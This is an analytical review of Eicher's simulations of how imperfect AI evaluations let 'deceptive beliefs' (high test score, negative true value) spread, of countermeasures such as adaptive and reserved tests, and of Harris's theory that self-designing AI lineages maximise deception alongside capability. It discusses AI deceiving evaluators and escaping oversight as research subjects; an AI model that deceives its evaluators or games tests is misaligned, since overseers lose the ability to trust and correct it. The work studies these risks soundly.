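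The next table shows how many of a model's 50 beliefs should be of each kind when ρ = 0.5, a value at which the test does carry information.

| Kind of belief | Average starting model | Winning model |
|---|---|---|
| Good, positive score | 17 | 23 |
| Good, negative score | 8 | 6 |
| Harmful, positive score (deceptive) | 8 | 10 |
| Harmful, negative score | 17 | 11 |

The winner has more deceptive beliefs but fewer harmful beliefs overall (21 instead of 25), and its average true value is higher. So the deceptive share can rise while the population improves. The deceptive share is useful for seeing what the test misses, but true value is the better measure to check first.

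Eicher also stresses that the deceptive beliefs that reach fixation vary between runs even at ρ = 0.8. A hand calculation suggests that the winning model at this ρ should have between five and six deceptive beliefs on average, with three to eight in most runs. This variation mostly reflects the small number of beliefs per model, much as 50 coin tosses rarely give exactly 25 heads. The winner's overall true value would still be positive in more than 99% of runs.

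### Does a small deceptive cluster grow?

In Level 2, Eicher replaces the single bell curve with the three clusters and varies the size of the deceptive one. With its proportion set to 0.1, deceptive beliefs make up 0.318 of the final population. In the draft, Eicher calls it troubling that the final proportion is higher even when few beliefs are deceptive at the start.

The 0.1 is the weight of one cluster, while the 0.318 is the share of beliefs across all clusters that have a positive score and a negative true value. The clusters overlap, so some beliefs in the benign and neutral clusters are deceptive too. Within each cluster, true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The two are independent, so the deceptive share of each cluster is the chance of a positive score multiplied by the chance of a negative true value.

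| Cluster | Average score | Average true value | Positive score | Negative true value | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 | 99% | 8% | 8% |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 | 75% | 42% | 31% |
| Deceptive | 0.7 | −0.7 | 99% | 92% | 91% |

The benign and neutral clusters each have a proportion of 0.3, so the three proportions add up to only 0.7. If the program rescales them to add up to 1, the deceptive cluster contains a seventh of all beliefs and the other two contain three sevenths each. The starting share of deceptive beliefs is then

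(3 × 0.080 + 3 × 0.315 + 1 × 0.910) ÷ 7 = 0.30

Almost all of the apparent rise from 0.1 to 0.318 was present before the first generation. At this setting, the neutral cluster contributes slightly more deceptive beliefs than the deceptive cluster. For a deceptive cluster of 0.5, the same calculation gives a starting share of 0.52, compared with the paper's reported final share of 0.553.

A small rise remains, of about one belief in 50 in the first case and between one and two in 50 in the second. Averages of 50 runs are typically off by about 0.01 here, so the rises, at two to three times that error, are probably real. Picking the best of 300 models should also produce such rises, because the winner should have fewer neutral beliefs, which score poorly, and more from both other clusters. Calculating this effect gives predicted final shares of 0.31 and 0.56, close to the reported 0.318 and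 0.553.

So deceptive beliefs spread in Level 2, but only along with benign ones, because the test favours both equally over neutral beliefs. Whether this does harm depends on which is more common. With a deceptive cluster of 0.1, the average true value should rise from 0.24 to about 0.27, even though the deceptive share also rises. With a cluster of 0.5, it should fall from −0.10 to about −0.13.

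Neutral beliefs have an average true value of 0.1, so losing them helps only if the beliefs that replace them average more than 0.1. With benign beliefs at 0.3, losing neutral beliefs helps when the deceptive cluster is smaller than about 0.22 and hurts when it is larger.

### What mutation adds

In Level 3, mutation swaps about 1% of a model's beliefs each time the model is copied, which lets the population improve on its best starting model. At β = 15, the final score reaches 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it. The average model starts at 0.55, so mutation nearly triples the gain, from about 0.15 to 0.41. Eicher's figure of a 38% increase understates this change because it compares only the final scores.

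The figure without mutation again matches the best of 300. Scores across the three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.38, so the standard deviation for averages of 50 beliefs is about 0.053. Adding 2.88 of these smaller standard deviations to the mean of 0.55 gives 0.70.

Mutation also makes β matter much more. A useful mutation might replace one belief with another that scores 0.5 higher, raising the model's overall score by about 0.01. The mutant then leaves about 16% more offspring than its relatives at β = 15, but only 1% more at β = 1. According to Kimura's formula, without competing mutants it would take over a population of 300 about a quarter of the time at β = 15 and 2% of the time at β = 1. Strong selection can therefore accumulate many small improvements that weak selection mostly loses.

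The population may not have finished improving by generation 100. The 50 highest-scoring beliefs in the pool should average about 1.4, well above 0.962. Either the scores were still climbing when the runs stopped, or new mutations were damaging good models as fast as selection could spread better ones. Longer runs would show which explanation is right.

The paper highlights that, with mutation, true value fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15, which suggests that raising the test score lowered real quality. But true value also ranged from −0.048 to −0.080 across values of β in the runs without mutation. An average of 50 runs is typically off by about 0.015, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.022, so the fall of 0.025 is barely larger than the typical error. Eicher would need about 300 runs at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this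 size.

There are nevertheless reasons to expect a small fall. Level 3 uses a deceptive cluster of 0.4, so the average true value starts at −0.04:

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.04

Strong selection with mutation removes most neutral beliefs and leaves benign and deceptive ones in their original ratio of three to four. If all neutral beliefs disappeared, the average would be

(0.3 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7) ÷ 0.7 = −0.10

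At a final score of 0.962, some neutral beliefs should remain and the expected true value is about −0.08, which is close to the reported figure. Picking the best starting model without mutation should give about −0.06, which is in the middle of the reported range.

This calculation supports Eicher's claim that mutation combined with strong selection can lower true value, but whether true value falls or rises depends on the cluster sizes. With a deceptive cluster of 0.1, the same process would raise true value from 0.24 towards 0.35. The paper also concludes that most of the simulated strategies collapse into deceptive models with high scores and low true value, but in Level 3, at least, true value started slightly negative and fell only a little further. Level 3 shows more clearly that the score rose by 0.41 without any improvement in true value, as one should expect when a test cannot separate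 the two main kinds of belief.

The number of questions had very little effect, although Eicher expected more questions to cover more beliefs. A hand calculation explains this too. If each question activates a tenth of the beliefs, 25 questions already reach 93% of them and 75 reach almost all. Increasing the number from 75 to 150 mainly makes the test count beliefs more evenly. As in the earlier example of a system with three beliefs, extra questions can't expose a deceptive belief.

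### Genetic linkage

Eicher explains some of the Level 3 results by genetic linkage. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's glossary entry *Linkage* defines this as the closeness of genes on the same chromosome. Each parent passes on a mixture of its two sets of chromosomes, and an exchange of DNA called recombination can separate genes that were together. The closer two genes are, the less often recombination separates them and the more likely offspring are to inherit both.

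When a gene that greatly improves survival takes over a population, variants closely linked to it also become common, even if they are harmful. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. Stephan (2021), in *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, credits the idea to a 1974 paper by Maynard Smith and Haigh. He adds that in organisms without recombination, such as bacteria, one such event can eliminate variation across an entire chromosome.

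Clonal animals show the long-term harm of inheriting a genome as one linked unit. Müller, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate*, compared an all-female lizard species that inherits its genome this way with the two sexual species from which it descends. Mutations that alter proteins had accumulated at significantly different rates in 102 genes, and in 84 of those the rate was higher in the clonal species.

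Eicher's models reproduce in much the same way. Each has one parent and inherits all of that parent's beliefs, except any that mutate. Every belief is therefore completely linked to the other 49 at every level of the simulation. At ρ = 0.5, about 17 of the 50 beliefs in the winning model should have negative scores. These beliefs lower the model's score but still reach fixation, because they happened to start in the same model as better-scoring ones.

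Complete linkage also explains why runs without mutation can't improve on the best starting model. *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Shaping Viral Genetic Diversity* points out that two useful mutations from different lineages can never come together without recombination, so the lineages compete and one may die out. The second-best model might have excellent beliefs that the best one lacks, but they disappear when its lineage dies out. If the program built each offspring from the beliefs of two parents, the population could combine good beliefs from different lineages. Developers sometimes merge real models, so this would be a reasonable variant to try.

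Eicher looks for linkage in a different place, in the runs where each question activates a group of similar beliefs more strongly than the rest. The effects on the final score at β = 15 were small:

| How questions activate beliefs | Without mutation | With mutation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.698 | 0.962 |
| By similarity | 0.712 | 0.992 |

With 50 runs per setting, these differences are probably too large to be chance. Eicher interprets them as evidence that similarity has little effect alone but strengthens the effect of mutation by letting low-scoring beliefs "piggy back" on high-scoring ones.

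The similarity setting changes how the test evaluates a model, but not how offspring inherit beliefs. Two beliefs that answer the same question are no more likely to pass to the same offspring than any other two beliefs in that model. The program assigns similarity vectors at random, without regard to a belief's cluster, score or true value, so similar beliefs are no more alike in quality than dissimilar ones.

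A final score of 0.992 also means that few low-scoring beliefs can be hitchhiking, unless the questions hardly activate them. Because mutation replaces beliefs one at a time, selection can remove a low-scoring belief without discarding the whole model. Most harmful beliefs that survive should therefore score well themselves.

A direct test would compare the existing runs with runs that allow recombination. If hitchhiking keeps harmful beliefs in the population, they should become rarer when offspring can inherit good beliefs without the harmful ones that accompanied them. The program could also record the score of each belief that reaches fixation, which would separate hitchhikers from beliefs that spread because of their own scores.

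For genetic linkage, Eicher cites *Where genotype is not predictive of phenotype* (Cooper, Krawczak and colleagues, 2013). That review is mainly about something else, reduced penetrance, in which people carry a disease-causing mutation without developing the disease. A healthy parent can pass on such a mutation, and the disease may then appear in a child. This is a good analogy for a belief that no question activates. Such a belief doesn't affect the test score and passes unnoticed to the next generation, but it could still do harm after release.

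### Assumptions Eicher acknowledges

The paper acknowledges several simplifications. The simulation treats beliefs as separate units that questions activate independently, gives every AI model the same number of beliefs, and adds up their effects. The beliefs' true values mostly stay fixed from the start, all evaluators are alike, and the starting distributions may not resemble real ones. The draft adds that an AI model always gives the same response to a question and that true value does not directly affect copying.

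Some of these assumptions only make the simulation easier to run and check. For example, adding up independent beliefs makes it possible to predict the outcome with a bell curve. More realistic interactions would probably make hand calculation impossible but would not necessarily change the effect of ρ.

The starting distributions matter more. Eicher gives the benign and deceptive clusters the same average score and makes the deceptive cluster larger in Level 3, and these two choices largely determine what happens to true value there. The paper has no measurements from real models to support either choice. Under strong selection with mutation, deceptive beliefs would gradually disappear if they scored even slightly lower than benign ones on average, and would take over if they scored slightly higher.

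The assumption that true value never affects copying is also doubtful for released models, because companies withdraw or retrain a model when its harms become obvious. Eicher suggests adding a severe penalty for models whose beliefs are harmful enough to cause a catastrophic failure. This would let selection remove the worst models even if they passed the test, though only after they had done some damage. The draft also raises the opposite possibility, that harmful beliefs might help a model fake its test results or do better on unrelated tests. In that case, the simulation would underestimate how fast such beliefs spread.

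Eicher's other proposals include networks of beliefs that strengthen or suppress one another, several evaluators with different criteria, and models that actively work against the test. A model of this last kind would choose its beliefs to maximise its test score minus λ times its true value. At λ = 0, its choice would depend only on the score. At λ above 0, it would choose harmful beliefs over good ones with the same score. Such a model would have something like a goal, whereas the deceptive beliefs in Levels 0 to 3 spread without one.

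## Testing countermeasures inside a simulation

Level 4 of Eicher's simulation changes the test while the population evolves, to see what an evaluator could do about deceptive beliefs. Only a combination of changes raised true value and reduced the share of deceptive beliefs without lowering the test score. Eicher attributes this to synergy between the changes. The combination clearly beat the baseline, but the experiment can't show which changes were necessary.

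### The scenarios and the statistics

The baseline has exact copying, a β of 5 and 75 fixed questions. In Eicher's draft, 30% of beliefs come from the benign cluster, 40% from the neutral one and 30% from the deceptive one. Six scenarios differ from this baseline.

| Scenario | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Mutation | Copying replaces about 1% of a model's beliefs |
| Coverage | A different setting controls how much of the belief pool the questions reach |
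| Correlated questions | Questions overlap more in the beliefs they activate |
| Adaptive test | The evaluator periodically adds questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs |
| Improving evaluator | The correlation between test scores and true values rises in steps |
| Combined | All of the above except correlated questions |

Eicher ran each scenario 53 times and compared its final test score, true value and deceptive share with the baseline's, making 18 comparisons in total. Each comparison uses a permutation test. The program pools the 106 results from a scenario and the baseline, then randomly splits them 10,000 times into two groups of 53. The p-value is the proportion of splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

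Even if no scenario had any effect, about one of the 18 comparisons would have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Eicher therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of comparisons divided by its rank. The improving evaluator's effect on true value had a p-value of 0.026 before correction and 0.059 after it. Since 0.059 is 0.026 × 18 ÷ 8, this result must rank eighth. The paper reports seven significant results, which rank first to seventh, so none of the other comparisons can be significant.

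| Scenario | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | **+0.150** | No clear change | No clear change |
| Coverage | +0.005 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Correlated questions | **+0.137** | No clear change | No clear change |
| Adaptive test | +0.010 | **−0.060** | No clear change |
| Improving evaluator | **−0.101** | +0.048 | **−0.044** |
| Combined | −0.006 | **+0.122** | **−0.087** |

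Bold marks a corrected p-value below 0.05. It was 0.017 for the adaptive test's effect on true value, 0.008 for the improving evaluator's effect on the deceptive share, and below 0.001 for the other five.

Even the best of these changes is modest. A hand calculation using the draft's cluster sizes gives the baseline a final true value of about 0.03 per belief and a deceptive share of about 0.46. The combined scenario would then end with a true value of about 0.15 and a deceptive share of about 0.38, so a typical model would still hold about 19 deceptive beliefs out of 50.

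### Why the single changes achieved little

Mutation raised the test score, as in Level 3, without making the models clearly better. The gain from correlated questions probably comes from a wider spread of scores, not from better models. If questions overlap, the test effectively counts fewer beliefs, and averages over fewer beliefs vary more from model to model, so the best of 300 models lies further above the mean. The reported gain is about the size expected if the test counted 14 beliefs per model instead of 50. A wider spread also strengthens selection at the same β, which is consistent with the rapid fixation Eicher observed. The coverage setting could help only a little, because 75 random questions already reach nearly every belief.

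The adaptive test made the models worse, perhaps because Eicher's scoring rule rewards models for holding the deceptive beliefs that the questions target. A deceptive belief's score is positive whichever question activates it. Suppose two models each average 0.50 over ten questions, and only one of them holds a deceptive belief with a score of 0.8. If the evaluator adds an eleventh question that activates only that belief, that model's average rises to 0.53. The program skips the question for the other model, whose average stays at 0.50.

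Eicher suggests instead that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population until it adapts. But without mutation, the population can adapt only by selecting among the models it still contains. Eicher also compares adaptive testing to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. When red-teamers succeed, they count the behaviour against the model. To do the same, the simulated evaluator would have to change the belief's score as well as add a question.

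The improving evaluator does change the scores, but probably too late and by too little. At β = 5, the descendants of a few starting models should make up most of the population by generation 20, when the draft schedules the first improvement. Selection would then have few differences left to act on. The draft gives a target ρ of 0.9 and an improvement rate of 0.05, but no formula. If each update adds 0.05 to ρ, or closes 5% of the remaining gap, four updates would raise it from 0 to only about 0.2.

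The fall in the deceptive share may also overstate the benefit. Suppose a belief has a true value of −0.9 and its score drops from 0.1 to −0.05 after an update. The belief no longer counts as deceptive, but the same models still hold it. If the program uses the updated scores to count deceptive beliefs, the share can fall without any change in the population. True value isn't affected by this relabeling, and its improvement was borderline. A count of all harmful beliefs, whatever their scores, would show how much of the fall came from a change in the population.

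### Where the evaluator gets its information

Both changes to the evaluator require the true values of beliefs, which the evaluator in the model isn't supposed to know. It needs them to identify deceptive beliefs and to bring test scores closer to the true values. The program can look these values up, but a real evaluator would have to discover them, so Level 4 assumes that the hardest part of the countermeasure is already solved.

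An early example of adaptive testing avoided this difficulty. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes how the computer scientist Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put lists in order through a fixed series of comparisons. He evolved test cases alongside them to expose their failures, which forced the networks towards general solutions. Anyone can check whether a list is in order, so every test case measured the real goal.

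Alignment evaluators have no such check. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude devised methods for reducing alignment failures. The company cautions that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure. It plans to improve Claude's ability to measure subtle failures, which would amount to raising ρ, but nobody can confirm that ρ has risen for failures no one has identified. An evaluator can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, for example by averaging more verdicts from the biased human judge in Mattsson's model.

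### The Red Queen interpretation

Eicher calls the improving evaluator's results a "Red Queen trap", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973, after finding that groups of species go extinct at a constant rate, although they might be expected to get better at surviving over time. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) explain the proposed cause in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*: an improvement in one species makes conditions worse for others, which then evolve a response.

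A Red Queen process needs two sides that keep adapting. In the improving-evaluator scenario, the models copy themselves exactly, so only the evaluator acquires anything new. A simpler explanation for the lower score is that the evaluator became stricter. Eicher describes the loss of score as economically destructive, but that depends on whether competing developers face the same stricter test. Of the Level 4 scenarios, only the combined one has both a changing test and models that acquire new beliefs.

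When both sides change, scores become hard to interpret. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. Selection kept favouring players that did better against their current opponents, but the two populations cycled about every 40 generations and never improved overall. Cartlidge and Bullock argue that a graph of such scores over time is effectively meaningless, because the opponents differ from one generation to the next.

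Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between progress against current, past, and new opponents. They report that cycles are the most common outcome of competitive experiments of this kind. An AI evaluator could cause a cycle by retiring questions about a flaw that had become rare, which would let the flaw return.

Researchers can look for cycles by running later models on earlier versions of the test. A simulation can store every generation, so it allows contests across time that biologists can rarely stage. The results can be ambiguous. Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published grids of such contests. Eight showed steady progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern that either cycling or random drift could produce. In a simulation of AI testing, the modeller can also check the true value.

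### Is there evidence of synergy?

Eicher calls the combined result an "emergent synergy" in which each mechanism compensates for the limitations of the others. Statisticians would call this an interaction, which *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) defines as how much each factor's effect depends on the levels of the others. Without an interaction, the combined effect would equal the sum of the separate effects.

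The separate effects of the adaptive test and the improving evaluator on true value add up to −0.012, and neither mutation nor coverage had a clear effect. The combination had an effect of +0.122. The gap is about 0.13, with a typical error of about 0.05 because the errors in the separate estimates accumulate. This is suggestive but not decisive evidence of an interaction.

There are also two plausible reasons for an interaction. Mutation creates new differences between models, and a better evaluator can select on them. Also, a question about a harmful belief stops rewarding that belief once the evaluator scores it correctly. In the example with eleven questions, changing the deceptive belief's score from 0.8 to −0.4 would lower the average score of a model that holds it from 0.53 to 0.42.

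However, the combined scenario differs from the separate ones in more than the number of measures. The draft lists these settings:

| Setting | Separate scenarios | Combined scenario |
|---|---|---|
| How questions activate beliefs | At random, except in the coverage scenario | Coverage setting of 0.6 |
| Generations between additions to the test | 15 | 12 |
| Generations between evaluator improvements | 20 | 18 |
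| Target ρ | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Over 100 generations, the shorter intervals allow eight additions to the test instead of six, and five evaluator improvements instead of four. If the published runs used these settings, part of the gain could come from applying the same measures more often, though probably only a small part. A quarter more evaluator improvements would raise a gain of 0.048 to about 0.06 if the effect grew in proportion.

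The paper's conclusion also overstates its results by claiming that the combination significantly improved all three measures, including the test score. The score fell by 0.006, with a corrected p-value of 0.554. The abstract more accurately states that the combination reduced deception while maintaining the score.

Eicher acknowledges that the study did not test the measures in pairs. It is therefore unclear whether mutation, adaptive questions and evaluator improvement are all necessary, or whether two of them would work as well.

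### Testing all eight combinations

The usual remedy is a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. Mutation, adaptive questions and evaluator improvement can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The coverage setting, update intervals and target ρ should be identical in all eight. Each combination should also start from the same set of random populations, because the starting models account for much of the variation between runs.

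*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends changing one factor at a time as a starting point when there are many factors and little time, but warns that this cannot reveal an advantage that requires two factors together. This method can also attribute an effect to the wrong factor. *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014) applied both this method and a full design, which varies the factors together, to simulated clouds of interstellar gas. Changing one factor at a time seemed to detect an effect of the magnetic field, but the full design showed that the effect came from an interaction between the field and the speed of the gas.

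The next table gives two sets of invented results. In both, the rows for adaptive questions, the improving evaluator and all three measures are close to Eicher's reported differences from the baseline, but the rows for pairs are entirely made up.

| Measures switched on | Final true value, case 1 (invented) | Final true value, case 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mutation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
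| Adaptive questions | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Improving evaluator | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mutation and adaptive questions | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Mutation and improving evaluator | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Adaptive questions and improving evaluator | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The interaction between two measures is the difference between the effect of one when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent. In case 1, mutation alone lowers true value by 0.01, from 0.03 to 0.02. If the evaluator is also improving, mutation raises true value by 0.07, from 0.08 to 0.15, so the interaction is 0.08. Adding adaptive questions to mutation and an improving evaluator changes nothing, so a developer could leave them out.

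In case 2, mutation lowers true value by 0.01 with or without the improving evaluator, so the two do not interact in the absence of the third measure. Neither do the other pairs. If the three separate effects added up, all three measures together would give 0.01. They give 0.15, so the benefit appears only when all three are present, which is the kind of synergy Eicher describes. A study that did not test the measures in pairs would report the same numbers in both cases.

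An interaction needs more runs than a simple comparison because it combines the errors of four averages. If the runs were independent, 53 runs per combination would give a typical error of about 0.03 for an interaction between two measures and 0.04 for one between all three. The experiment would therefore detect an interaction of 0.08 between two measures about 80% of the time.

A researcher with limited computing power could test only some of the combinations, an approach called a fractional design. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that this makes some effects impossible to separate. For example, a study that ran only the three single measures and the full combination could not distinguish the effect of mutation from an interaction between the other two measures. Because this experiment is meant to measure interactions, all eight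 combinations are worth the extra computing.

### Adding a reserved test

The eight combinations would also need a common measure, because adaptive questions and an improving evaluator change what the test score means. A reserved test can provide this measure through a fixed set of questions that the evaluator gives to every generation but never uses to choose parents, write new questions or adjust the scoring. If the ordinary score rises while the reserved score stays flat, selection has probably favored systems that exploit peculiarities of the ordinary test.

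In Eicher's program, a reserved test should give each belief a second score with its own errors. If the test only used new questions, a deceptive belief would pass them as easily as it passes the ordinary questions. The modeller should also vary how closely the second score's errors match those of the first test.

The Price equation predicts what happens in a correlated normal population with exact copying. Suppose both tests have the same correlation ρ with true value, all spreads are equal, and c is the correlation between the two tests' errors. Then

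expected gain in reserved score = (ρ² + c(1 − ρ²)) × gain in ordinary score

The expected gain in true value is still ρ times the gain in the ordinary score. It does not depend on c, because the reserved test is not used for selection.

| ρ of both tests | Correlation of errors (c) | Gain in ordinary score | Gain in reserved score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
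| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

A real evaluator sees only the two scores. If both rise by 0.40, the models may have improved by 0.20 or not at all, because tests with identical blind spots always give the same score. The smaller rise of 0.10 is better evidence of real improvement if the evaluator knows that the tests' errors are independent, because then only an increase in true value could have raised both scores.

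Researchers can estimate how much two tests' misses overlap by running both on models with planted flaws, like those that Sheshadri and colleagues built. If each test misses 20% of the flawed models, and both miss the same 18% instead of the 4% expected from independent errors, the second test adds little. This check covers only the kinds of flaw that researchers thought to plant, so both tests could still miss kinds that the researchers overlooked.

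A reserved test also becomes less informative with use. If a developer runs all eight combinations and adopts the one with the highest reserved score, the reserved test has become part of selection. The same thing happens to a misalignment detector when developers train against it. Choosing once among eight options does limited damage, but a developer who does this for every release will gradually select for flaws that both tests miss, and will need new questions whose errors differ from those of the old ones.

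## When AI systems design their own successors

Mutation in Eicher's simulation swaps one belief for another at random. An AI system that designed its own successor would choose the changes deliberately, so random mutation is a poor model of that process. Harris's mathematical theory replaces random mutation with design. In this theory, under certain conditions, the population approaches the highest fitness that any descendant of the first program can reach. If deceiving evaluators raises fitness, deception approaches its maximum as well.

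Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed AI system yet designs its own successors or sets its own research agenda. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, while people still chose the goals. By September, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers still lack a clear framework for predicting where full self-design would lead. Harris provides one for the narrower question of what kinds of program become common.

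### A one-way tree of programs

Harris arranges programs in a tree, with the first program at the root and branches leading from each program to the successors it might propose. Descendants never turn back into their ancestors, and even an exact copy counts as a new program one step further from the root. In standard models of mutation, by contrast, a trait that changes can change back, so a population moves around within a fixed set of types.

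Each program n has a fitness f_n and a probability Q_mn of proposing each possible successor m. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, the next generation contains

y_m(t+1) = Σ Q_mn f_n y_n(t)

where the sum runs over all programs n. Humans set the fitness values by deciding how much computing power each program receives. They therefore control how many successors a program has, while the program controls what those successors are like.

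A one-way tree never settles into the stable mix of types that ordinary mutation produces, so the outcome can depend on the first program and on what its descendants tend to propose.

Human control of fitness may also be weaker in practice than in the model. Conitzer describes people approving each step, but increasingly because the AI argues that the step is safe. He compares them to a judge who is unlikely to overrule an opaque system that has labelled a defendant "high-risk". If approval became a formality, the theorems would still hold, but nobody would be deliberately choosing the fitness function.

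### Why fitness can fall

Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two programs, J and K. J has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. K and all its descendants have fitness 1.5.

| Generation | Size of J's lineage | Size of K's lineage | J's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 67% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 57% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.38 | 47% | 1.26 |
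| 10 | 3 | 57.7 | 5% | 1.48 |

Average fitness almost halves in one generation, because selection favours J and J designs poor successors. In the Price equation, the loss in transmission outweighs the gain from selection. Average fitness then recovers, but only towards 1.5.

Harris measures long-run success by the *lineage exponent*. If Z_n(s) is the size of program n's lineage after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation, and it equals 1 for J and 1.5 for K. (The limit need not exist if growth keeps fluctuating, in which case Harris uses upper and lower bounds.)

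Exponents can only stay the same or fall along a line of descent, because a program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants. A lineage whose exponent is below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it starts.

In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A line that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2, but a line that gets worse in the first generation can never exceed 1. Only programs produced by an unbroken series of improvements have descendants that keep a share in the long run.

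*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a real population in which short-term success led to extinction. The population contained 100 tiny language models, each of which produced the code and data for training its offspring. Selection favored models that used fewer resources to replicate. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. The population died out in generation 18 because the mutant's offspring couldn't replicate. In Harris's terms, the mutant had very high fitness and a lineage exponent of zero.

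### Keeping exact copies

Harris first considers a mild safeguard called η-preservation, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The geometric mean of average fitness over time then can't settle below η × f\*, where f\* is the highest reachable fitness. This guarantee is weak if η is small, and it allows average fitness to fluctuate forever.

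For example, in a main line of programs with a fitness of 1, half of each program's offspring could continue the line. The other half could start side lines, which have a fitness of 0 if they start in even generations and 0.5 if they start in odd ones. If half the offspring in each side line keep their parent's fitness and the rest have a fitness of 0, average fitness ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.625, although the population always contains some programs with a fitness of 1.

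The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a *locked copy*, which is a program with the same fitness that produces only further locked copies of itself. A developer could achieve this by keeping a frozen version of every system and letting it compete unchanged. Harris proves that, with η-locking and a finite f\*, average fitness approaches f\* and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to it.

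To illustrate the proof, suppose f\* is 2 and η is 0.1, and divide the population into locked programs with fitness above 1.9 and all other programs.

1. Some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation and never leave the locked group.
2. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 1.9. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed this. An unlocked program with a higher fitness has at most 2 offspring on average, and at least a tenth of them join the locked group, which leaves at most 1.8 outside it.
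3. The locked group therefore eventually outgrows the rest by at least 2.6% per generation, and its share approaches 100%.

The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, and innovation nearly stops. Hintze observed a related pressure in another experiment, where each small model had a fixed computing budget. The share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero and so end its own evolution.

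A reachable design may also be very unlikely. Harris treats the population as a continuous quantity, so even a design that programs propose once in a trillion times gets a tiny share of the population, and that share can grow. A real population of a few hundred systems would probably never contain that design.

### How long a takeover takes

The theorem doesn't say how quickly fitness approaches its maximum. Suppose a variant with a fitness of 2.1 makes up 1% of a population in which every other program has a fitness of 2.0. Its odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by 5% per generation, so it needs

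ln(99) ÷ ln(2.1/2.0) ≈ 94 generations

to reach half the population. That is most of a century if a generation is a yearly release, but about three months if it is a day of automated search. With a fitness of 2.01, the variant would need about 920 generations.

These figures assume that the variant spreads only by being copied. Directed change can be much faster, because other programs can acquire the same improvement themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models individuals who choose between two actions, only one of which pays off in any generation. The chance that the first action pays off rises permanently from 40% to 60%, after which the population grows fastest if 60% of its members choose that action. At the start, one individual in 10,000 comes from a lineage that already behaves this way.

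Selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the growth lost to outdated behaviour. When individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22. When each lineage also generated a modified version of itself before learning, it took 6.2, and with ten versions to choose from, it took 3.9. Part of this speed comes from the optimistic assumption that every modification moves in the right direction and only its size is random.

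Lo and Zhao also gave the search a wrong target. Suppose the evaluator favours choosing the first action 50% of the time instead of 60%. The lineages then approach 50% as quickly as they would have approached 60%, and generating more versions gets them there sooner. The few individuals that behaved correctly from the start multiply slightly faster and eventually take over, but a hand calculation suggests they would need about 450 generations to reach half the population. They take over only because reproduction in this model depends on real outcomes. If the evaluator's score determined which individuals reproduced, as in Eicher's simulation, selection would favour the wrong target too.

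### Why selection maximises both usefulness and deception

In Harris's model of deception, a program receives more computing power for being useful and also for making evaluators think better of it than they should. Its fitness is the sum of the two contributions:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C comes from genuine capability and f_D from deception. Harris assumes that the two evolve independently, so a program's deceptiveness doesn't affect how likely it is to design a capable successor, and its capability doesn't affect how likely it is to design a deceptive one.

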